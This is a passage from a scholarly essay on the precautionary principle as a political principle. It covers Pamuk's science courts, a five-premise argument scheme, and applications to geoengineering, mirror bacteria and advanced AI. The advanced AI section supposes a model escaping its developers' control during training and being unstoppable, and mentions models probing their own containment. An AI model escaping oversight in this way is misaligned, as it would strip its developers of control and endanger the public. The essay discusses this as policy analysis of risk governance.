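That is a good reply about trust, but it does not show that a jury would judge the mosquitoes correctly. Pamuk may not need to show this. Cole (2023), in another review of her book, notes that she portrays neither scientists as scheming technocrats nor the public as a repository of wisdom. Her case for the court survives if the hearing exposes the experts' assumptions well enough for jurors to decide by their own values. Whether lay people can do this when two virologists disagree is an empirical question, and the cases of wolves and screening ages are weak evidence on it. Giving each side equal time can also make a fringe view look as well supported as the view of nearly every specialist.

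### Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar's defence

Others have defended precaution by name on political grounds. In 2010 the legal scholar Oren Perez proposed a democratic framework for regulating nanotechnology, in an article on precaution and the limits of scientific knowledge. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, two philosophers at the University of Granada, give the fullest defence in *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle* (2023).

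They concede that good decision-making does not always require precaution, which here means putting safety before gains. Heroes put gains first, sometimes for excellent moral reasons. So if precaution is ever obligatory, something special about the risk must make it so. They suggest that it is obligatory when the risk falls on people who have not agreed to it, an idea they take from earlier moral defences of the principle. For example, someone may choose to play Russian roulette with their own life but not with another person's, however small the chance of death.

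Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar use road traffic to argue that the precautionary principle is political rather than moral. Cars kill people who never agreed to the danger, and societies accept these deaths partly for the sake of faster and cheaper transport. They hold that a moral obligation does not give way to convenience, so if precaution were a moral principle, ordinary safety policy would be thoroughly immoral. In their account, ethics is about what I should do regarding other people's ends, while politics is about what we shall do regarding our ends as a community. A precautionary policy makes the duty not to impose risks compatible with everything else the community wants, so a country suffering from famine may reasonably accept farming methods that a rich country would reject.

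To make this usable, they propose an argument scheme that anyone who appeals to precaution would have to follow. It has five premises:

1. The technology or practice is meant to bring about some benefit and can do so.
2. It is scientifically plausible that it would cause a certain harm.
3. The harm is significant.
4. There is no morally acceptable scenario in which the potential victims would give informed consent to the risk.
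5. If the harm happened, the benefit would not make up for it.

If all five conditions hold, the remedy depends on the available alternatives and safeguards. If a practicable alternative offers the same benefit without a risk people have not consented to, society must use it. If no such alternative exists but satisfactory safeguards do, the technology may go ahead only with those safeguards. If neither exists, society must ban the technology until new evidence justifies reconsidering it. The authors offer this as a first draft and say each community should settle its own version, preferably through public debate.

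They test the scheme on a 2001 dispute in which Ireland asked an international tribunal to act against Britain's authorisation of two nuclear plants that would release waste into the Irish Sea. Ireland argued that even low doses of radiation could harm living things. Britain answered that Ireland had not made even a preliminary case for concern. The tribunal avoided the precautionary principle in its order, but two of its judges thought that the principle applied and shifted the burden of proof to Britain. Under the scheme, the tribunal would have asked whether Ireland had a scientifically plausible account of how the waste could cause harm, and neither country would have had to prove how likely that harm was. The question of plausibility is clearer, but Britain had in effect already answered no, so the two sides might have had much the same argument.

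Much of this agrees with Pamuk, though the differences matter more. Both accounts are based on consent, treat a plausible mechanism as enough to start the discussion, and accept that a society may sometimes choose boldness. But Pamuk argues that a democracy *may* restrict research, whereas the scheme concludes that the community *must* impose a ban when the premises hold and no milder measure is enough. Pamuk also wants citizens to give or refuse something like consent, while premise 4 concerns consent that the victims might imaginably give. She values democracy because the people at risk are entitled to a say. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar recommend public debate because they expect it to produce better decisions, which they call an empirical hypothesis. They describe politics as a kind of prudential reasoning by a community about its own goals. In that respect their principle is still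 close to a decision rule, with the community replacing the single chooser.

### The four objections again

Vagueness is the objection that the political reading answers best. A rule meant to produce an answer by itself fails if nobody can say what "serious" means, but people applying a standard after a hearing can tolerate some looseness, as they do with "reasonable doubt" in criminal trials. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, similarly calls the principle flexible and "not a prescribed formula" in *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition*. However, this looseness makes decisions less predictable. Two juries may treat similar projects differently, and a laboratory cannot know in advance which jury it will face. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar reduce this problem by fixing the scheme before any case arises, though people will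 still argue over words such as "plausible" and "significant".

Pamuk's version of the principle avoids paralysis because it permits a ban without requiring one. But the jury still has to choose between risking a laboratory disaster and risking a pandemic that nobody can stop, and permission to do either doesn't help it choose. Sunstein complained that people see one danger at a time. The science court's adversarial hearing is a reasonable remedy because it gives someone the job of describing the pandemic.

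The missing threshold is a harder problem. Part of it is deciding how bad an outcome must be before a society gives up benefits to avoid it, a question of value that citizens can properly settle. The other part is deciding how much evidence makes a threat a real possibility, which the political reading mostly leaves to the jury. The philosopher Jonathan Birch gives jurors more definite guidance. He proposes four tests of whether a precaution is proportionate, designed for a citizens' assembly to apply: whether the measure is permissible in principle, adequate, reasonably necessary and consistent. He applies them to the border and school closures of the Covid pandemic. The tests help an assembly choose a response once it takes a threat seriously, but are less useful for deciding which threats deserve that attention.

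As for inconsistency, Peterson's and Stewart's theorems concern what a single chooser can coherently prefer, so they do not apply to Pamuk's position, which is about what is permitted. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar do defend an obligation, and they argue that a valid scheme cannot lead from its premises to contradictory conclusions. This is true of any one use of the scheme, but an opponent could use it twice, once against the research and once against the ban. They reply that anyone who uses the scheme against a precaution must first grant, under premise 1, that the precaution works. This answers a climate sceptic who calls emissions cuts both useless and dangerous, but not someone who agrees that a ban would prevent a laboratory disaster and expects it to lead to more deaths in a pandemic. Premise 5 then depends on which catastrophe would be worse if it happened. Once both are plausible,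 their likelihood plays no part, which was the problem with maximin.

A group can also contradict itself when none of its members does. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar count it as an advantage that participants would judge each premise separately instead of the whole case at once. Suppose three jurors all accept premises 1 and 3, agree that there are no alternatives or safeguards, and vote on the rest:

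| | Harm is plausible (2) | Victims could not accept the risk (4) | Benefit would not make up for the harm (5) | Supports a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First juror | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second juror | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third juror | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Every premise passes by two votes to one, so the scheme requires a ban that all three jurors oppose. The authors want deliberation rather than just a count, and discussion might bring the jurors closer together before they vote. If it does not, the community must decide whether to follow the votes on the premises or those on the conclusion, and the scheme leaves that open.

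### Majority rule

If citizens settle every hard question, the political principle may just be majority rule. Pamuk's conditions for a ban set some limits, but they have little effect if the majority that wants the ban also judges whether they have been met.

Pamuk is at least clear that winning an election is not enough to make political control of research legitimate. In *How to Save Science*, an essay published in September 2026, she discusses a proposal by the US Office of Management and Budget for political review of federal research grants, under which presidential appointees could end projects "for convenience". She argues that replacing the unaccountable judgement of scientific elites with that of appointees is "no improvement in democratic legitimacy". A government that stops research without a public hearing of the evidence therefore cannot use her argument to support its decision.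 Governments have used precaution in roughly this way before. The OECD reports several cases involving energy technologies where officials invoked the principle for decisions that arguably came from existing perceptions of risk and political pressures, without real deliberation.

A randomly chosen jury may also disagree with the majority of the public. Suppose 55 per cent of the public would allow a line of research, 45 per cent would ban it, and nobody changes their mind at the hearing. A jury of 13 would vote for a ban about 36 per cent of the time, and a panel of 301 would do so about 4 per cent of the time. Pamuk's convention of hundreds could therefore speak for the public with some confidence, but a science court with a jury of ordinary size could not. A legislature would have good reason to treat such a jury's verdict as advice, but if the legislature can ignore the verdict, citizens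 have less power than Pamuk wants them to have.

Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar face a different version of the problem. They hold that precaution is obligatory because present-day societies value protection from harm that people have not consented to, so a society that stopped valuing this protection would have no political duty to be careful. Its victims could still complain of a moral wrong, but they could not appeal to the precautionary principle.

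### People outside the vote

Pamuk says that decisions about risky science should include everyone affected. She also says that a national panel can make these decisions even when the consequences are global, since some authority has to fund or permit the research. These two claims are hard to reconcile, because a panel drawn from the US population would represent about 4 per cent of the people a failed geoengineering experiment might harm.

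When a country permits dangerous research, it exposes foreigners to a risk they had no chance to refuse. When it bans the research, it deprives them of a possible benefit, which is usually a weaker complaint, though not where the research might have produced a vaccine they needed. If the argument rests on consent, a national panel has better standing to stop research than to approve it on the world's behalf.

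Premise 4 has an advantage over an actual vote when the victims are future people, who cannot sit on any panel. It does not require knowing what they prefer, only that nobody today can imagine them finding the risk acceptable. However, present-day citizens have to do the imagining, and premise 5 lets them weigh the benefit to themselves against the harm to their descendants. The political theorist Catriona McKinnon would take some of these choices away from them. She proposes a new international crime of "postericide", which, according to University of Exeter's *Manuscript workshop on Postericide* (2026), would cover intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about human extinction. No national majority could authorise such conduct. The proposal protects future people only from extinction, and courts would have to decide what counts as reckless when the science is unsettled.

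## The argument applied to geoengineering, dangerous biology and advanced AI

Pamuk argues that a democracy may put research off limits, but she rarely says which research. When an interviewer asked her in Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022), she answered that the choice is collective and that her own opinions are only those of a citizen. She discusses some technologies as examples but barely discusses advanced AI.

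### Pamuk's own examples

In her 2021 article, Pamuk mentions killer robots and geoengineering. Killer robots, or lethal autonomous weapons, combine AI with machinery that can kill. In her book, she distinguishes them from older automated weapons, which carry out tasks people set in advance. A killer robot could learn new behaviour on the battlefield and act in ways nobody predicted. In 2015 more than a thousand AI and robotics experts signed an open letter asking for a ban before anyone built such weapons. They feared that one country's programme would start an arms race and that terrorists and dictators would eventually get the weapons.

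Supporters answer that killer robots might kill fewer bystanders than soldiers do. Pamuk's book mentions this possible benefit, and her argument covers only technologies that promise significant benefits. In the Undark interview, however, she tentatively offered killer robots as an example of research with no conceivable benefit. A ban is easy to defend if that is right, but if the supporters are right, a ban would also lead to deaths, which its defenders would have to justify.

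Her example from biology is research on lethal viruses. In 2014 the US government imposed a moratorium on work to make viruses more dangerous, because it feared an accidental pandemic, and lifted it three years later. Pamuk complained to Undark that it was very hard to find any record of the reasoning behind these decisions, although the consequences could be planetary. She did not tell Undark that either decision was wrong. In May 2025 President Trump paused federal funding for what he called "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that give a pathogen new abilities. Without a record of why the earlier moratorium ended, citizens can't easily tell whether the science has changed since then or whether only the government has.

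Pamuk's writing on AI is mainly about its use. Nuffield College's *Zeynep Pamuk* lists the impact of AI and automation on democracy among her research interests. In 2023 she reviewed a book by the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who holds that AI can calculate but cannot judge, because judgement requires caring about the world. Smith fears that people will hand over decisions that need judgement to AI. Pamuk replied that people often judge badly too, so the choice between people and AI should depend on how often each makes mistakes and how bad the mistakes are. She thought that AI did not, for now, seem wilfully subversive or manipulative, and that removing the human might sometimes be better.

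That attitude is more relaxed than her chapter on dangerous research might suggest. The chapter lists AI that goes rogue and destroys humanity among the disasters that can dominate the public imagination, but it does not assess the danger. Anyone who applies her case for bans to superintelligence is therefore extending it, and she might not agree with the result.

### Solar geoengineering

The form of geoengineering that Pamuk discusses is spraying sulphates into the upper atmosphere. This might slow warming and the melting of ice, but it might also damage the ozone layer or shift the monsoons. If the spraying stopped suddenly, temperatures would rise fast.

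The European Union's treaties apply the precautionary principle to environmental policy, and Davies and Vinders (2025), in *Geoengineering, the Precautionary Principle, and the Search For Climate Safety*, examine what this means for geoengineering research. They find the case unusual for two reasons. Regulators normally use the principle to protect a safe status quo from something new, but a warming planet is not safe. Nor has anyone yet used the principle to restrain research, which usually counts as the cautious choice because people learn more about the danger from it.

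Small geoengineering experiments need not harm anyone, but opponents worry about how people will respond to them. Research may commit institutions to a technique and make deployment hard to stop. It may alarm other countries, as a weapons programme does before the weapon is ready. It may also persuade the public that technology will solve climate change, so that governments cut emissions less. Davies and Vinders compare this last argument to rejecting a treatment for lung cancer because smokers might stop trying to quit. They don't find such arguments ridiculous, and they conclude that precaution should cover plausible political risks. But that standard also covers the opposite risk, that humanity will face a climate emergency with no tested way of responding.

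Research into geoengineering can raise or lower the overall risk of disaster. Suppose, for illustration, that without research there is a 10 per cent chance that some government tries geoengineering in desperation, and a 50 per cent chance that the attempt ends in disaster. The overall risk is then 5 per cent. Research makes the technique safer, so that only 10 per cent of attempts would end in disaster, but it also makes an attempt more likely. If the chance of an attempt rises to 40 per cent, the overall risk falls to 4 per cent. If it rises to 60 per cent, the overall risk rises to 6 per cent. People who agree entirely about the physics can therefore disagree about the research because they have different expectations of what politicians will do.

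Davies and Vinders conclude that the precautionary principle mostly imposes a procedure. Officials must survey what is known about the risks on both sides, including the political ones, and may then decide which risks to accept. Any restriction must also be the mildest that keeps the risk within the chosen limit. Officials would therefore have to consider computer models separately from work on spraying equipment, and ask whether legally separating geoengineering from emissions targets could address the worry about complacency. This procedure is close to Pamuk's division of labour between experts and citizens. Her science court fits it less well because, according to Oxford Political Review, the court would usually take yes-or-no questions, and geoengineering needs separate answers for several kinds of research.

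### Mirror life

Biologists have proposed a way to give such answers for mirror life. Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things use only one. A mirror organism would be made of the opposite forms. In December 2024 a group of prominent scientists wrote in the journal *Science* that nobody should create one. They feared that predators and immune systems would fail to control mirror bacteria, which could then devastate ecosystems.

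Devaraj, Isaacs and colleagues, in *Building Decision Points Into Research’s Slipperiest Slopes*, agree with the ban but object that it leaves the earlier steps unclear. When they wrote, in 2025, nobody could build even an ordinary bacterium from synthetic molecules. Scientists had already made mirror proteins, though, and one laboratory had made parts of a mirror ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins in a cell. Read loosely, the ban permits everything until the last step is almost trivial. Read strictly, it could forbid much of biochemistry. The group suggests five possible barriers on the way down, each of which would stop research before it produced one of the following:

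1. an ordinary ribosome built from scratch
2. a mirror ribosome
3. a membrane or cell wall with mirror machinery inside it
4. a mirror cell that can reproduce in the laboratory
5. a mirror cell that can live outside tightly controlled conditions

They suggest that building a mirror ribosome could be the forbidden step for now, because no mirror cell can live without one and nobody could build one without noticing. Stopping earlier would mean giving up research on ordinary proteins. Waiting to stop until the membrane would be risky, because by then scientists or companies might have invested too much to turn back. Pamuk makes the same point about commitments in general, and it helps decide where to set the limit here.

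A good barrier, in their view, is easy to recognise and has an obvious moral point. The line between editing a patient's own cells and making changes that descendants inherit has lasted for 50 years. A rule that allowed gene editing only for "serious" diseases would be much weaker, since people disagree about whether deafness is one. When research reaches a barrier, it stops while scientists and the public decide whether to keep or move it.

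Banning a single step avoids much of Clarke's dilemma, because the ban can be strict without ending the whole field. It could still block useful work, since a mirror ribosome could make longer-lasting drugs. It also depends on experts knowing the path well enough to identify the steps nobody can skip. Devaraj and colleagues want public deliberation at the barriers, but if specialists have already chosen the possible stopping points, citizens have less control over the agenda than Pamuk would give them.

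### Advanced AI

AI has no obvious equivalent of the mirror ribosome. The abilities of AI systems tend to grow gradually, so a limit at some level may look as arbitrary as the line between serious and other diseases. The stages of a model's development are easier to tell apart. A company trains the model, lets its own staff use it, and then releases it, which is when most regulation of technology begins.

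#### Harm before release

Pamuk had to argue that harm from later use can justify limits on research. With advanced AI, though, part of the danger may arise during the research itself. If a model escaped its developers' control during training or testing, a rule that applied only to released models would come too late. In this respect, AI research is more like work on lethal viruses than like computer modeling of the atmosphere, because the thing being studied can escape from the laboratory.

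Pamuk's argument would still require a scientifically plausible route from such an escape to catastrophe. That route is short for killer robots because they are already armed. A general-purpose model has no weapons of its own, so supporters of a restriction would have to explain what it could do after escaping and why nobody could stop it.

AI models could face barriers like those for mirror life, with one review before staff use a model and another before its release. Pamuk told Undark that trusting scientists to monitor and restrain themselves is not a sufficient answer to high-risk research. A company reviewing its own model would have even more reason to be lenient if it expected to profit from the result.

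#### Public concern

By Pamuk's argument, public fear of AI should carry some weight even if experts consider the evidence of harm insufficient. But people may worry about AI's effect on jobs or schools without fearing a catastrophe or wanting research to stop. Pamuk asks citizens to examine a fear before they act on it, so general unease about AI is a better reason for a public hearing than for a ban.

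A hearing also has to examine the concerns that opponents actually have. In Democracy Paradox's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Role of Science and Expertise in a Democracy* (2021), Pamuk recalls the dispute over genetically modified crops. Laboratory studies repeatedly showed that the crops did not harm human cells, but many opponents were worried about ecosystems and about farmers becoming dependent on the seeds. The companies had little incentive to fund research on those questions, and the opponents ended up looking unscientific. AI companies could make the same mistake by testing whether a model helps people build weapons, which will not reassure someone who fears that a few firms will become too powerful.

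Pamuk also worries that the developers of a technology can shape how the public imagines it. Voters may get their information about a proposed restriction on AI from the AI products it would restrict.

#### The cost of a restriction

A ban on training more powerful models would let scientists keep whatever help current models give them, but they would lose whatever the next models could have added.

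That loss is hard to estimate, even for science in general. Pamuk told Democracy Paradox that nobody has assessed on a large scale what public money for research achieves. It helped produce the mRNA vaccines against Covid, but in the 1990s it was also meant to pay for the superconducting supercollider, an expensive physics project that had no clear benefit and failed. The value of a future AI model would depend on what held research back. If testing new drugs still took as long as before, a model that only proposed them faster would bring fewer cures than its speed suggests. A model that could also help with the testing would be worth far more, and a ban might prevent it from being built.

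#### Who could decide

The interviewer for Oxford Political Review objected that Pamuk's book says too little about privately funded research. This is a real gap for AI, because withdrawing public grants, the milder power she defends elsewhere, has little effect on a company that pays for its own training runs. To restrain such a company, a legislature would have to ban an activity or require permission for it.

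The legislature would also have to choose when to require permission. Approval before release would come too late to prevent an accident during training. Approval before training would come early enough, but officials would have to judge a model that did not yet exist. Inspecting the work as it went on would give officials better evidence, but the company would by then have spent more money and have more reason to resist a halt.

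Pamuk told Undark that decisions about very high-risk research should be made collectively, or at least by "authorized political representatives". An act of Congress would meet that minimum. Her science court could advise on the hardest choices, such as whether a company may start training a much more powerful model. Its advice would not be binding, because she is reluctant to give a few randomly chosen citizens power over everyone else. But she suggested to Democracy Paradox that politicians who reject the advice might have to convene another court. In AI cases, the citizens hearing the companies' claims and their critics' replies would work for neither side.

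### Rivals abroad

Pamuk thinks that how far rivals abroad would undermine a national ban depends on the technology. When she wrote her book, one researcher estimated that fewer than a hundred people worldwide were working on spraying sulphates, and only one American team was close to large field experiments. A US government ban could have stopped such experiments for some time. She puts killer robots at the other extreme, because their military advantage is so great that only an international ban would work. Advanced AI is nearer to that extreme, because companies in both the United States and China are training powerful models.

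Suppose two countries each run a programme with a 5 per cent chance of causing a global disaster, and the two risks are independent. Together they create a risk of about 9.8 per cent. If one country bans its programme and the other carries on, the risk falls to 5 per cent, so the ban helps even though the rival ignores it. If the rival becomes careless once it is ahead, and its own risk doubles to 10 per cent, the ban has made things slightly worse. If the rival relaxes and takes more time over safety, the risk falls below 5 per cent. The objection therefore depends on a prediction about how the rival will react, and its supporters often take the pessimistic one for granted. They are right, however, that the country that stops may be dominated by the one that did not, a danger this calculation does not include.

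A defender of political precaution can reply that a rival's recklessness does not entitle a government to expose its own citizens to a risk they have refused. This is persuasive if the citizens understood that refusing might leave them weaker than the rival. The defender can also propose measures that give rivals less of an advantage, such as secure containment or a ban that takes effect when other countries adopt one. The objection has much less force against these measures, since a country gains little from an AI model that escapes its own laboratory.

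### The victims of delay

If research would have produced a cure, some people will die because of the delay, though nobody will know who they were. Pamuk partly answers this objection with her remark to Democracy Paradox that democratic decisions are always reversible. A society can lift a ban next year, whereas it can't undo a catastrophe. But lifting the ban won't help patients who have already died, so a defender of the ban must show that the delay did some good.

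In the first form of the research example, with a 5 per cent chance of disaster, going ahead is worth +45. Suppose a year's pause reduces the value of success from 100 to 90. If safety work during that year cuts the chance of disaster to 3 per cent, going ahead afterwards is worth about +57, and the pause was a good idea. If the chance falls only to 4.5 per cent, going ahead is worth about +41, and the pause did more harm than good. If nobody learns anything during the pause, it only reduces the expected value. This favours restrictions that come with a research programme and an end date over an indefinite ban, though Pamuk's framework permits both.

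People who complain about delay often appeal to the innovation principle, a warning that regulation suppresses technological progress. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (2025), a working paper from Lancaster University, argues that weak versions of the two principles are compatible in the case of AI. Under both, a regulator must consider the expected losses from wrongly stopping a technology and from wrongly allowing it. She should stop it if the expected loss from wrongly allowing it is much larger, and allow it if the reverse is true. If neither loss is much larger, the best policy is to wait and monitor, for instance through a regulatory sandbox, which lets companies test AI for a limited time and on a limited scale.

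In the research example, stopping safe research causes a loss of 100, and allowing unsafe research causes a loss of 1,000. If the regulator waits whenever neither expected loss is more than twice the other, she allows the research when the chance of disaster is below about 4.8 per cent, stops it above about 16.7 per cent, and waits in between. This rule is a sensible improvement on a single cut-off, but it still needs estimates that are missing under deep uncertainty. It also assumes that a trial can stay small, which is more plausible for a hiring tool or a medical chatbot in a sandbox than for a model that might escape from one.

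In *Anti-Precaution*, Perez and Coglianese (2026) reject the assumption, which they find in both camps, that regulation always tries to avoid risk. Sometimes the law authorises a controlled danger to prevent a larger one. Foresters burn undergrowth to leave less fuel for wildfires, and companies pay hackers to break into their systems before criminals do. Perez and Coglianese count the governance of geoengineering research as another example. An AI developer that set a model to look for weaknesses in its own containment would follow the same logic.

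An AI company could stretch this idea to cover its whole business by claiming that it must build dangerous systems to prepare the world for worse ones. The comparison with a controlled fire is then doubtful, because a forester knows roughly how far the fire can spread. Perez and Coglianese themselves treat liability, compensation and the fair distribution of risk as central problems for anti-precaution. A law could deal with part of this by making AI developers liable for harm their models cause others. But compensation is little help after a catastrophe, when there may be nobody able to pay it, so the people exposed to the risk have good reason to want a say before a dangerous system is built.
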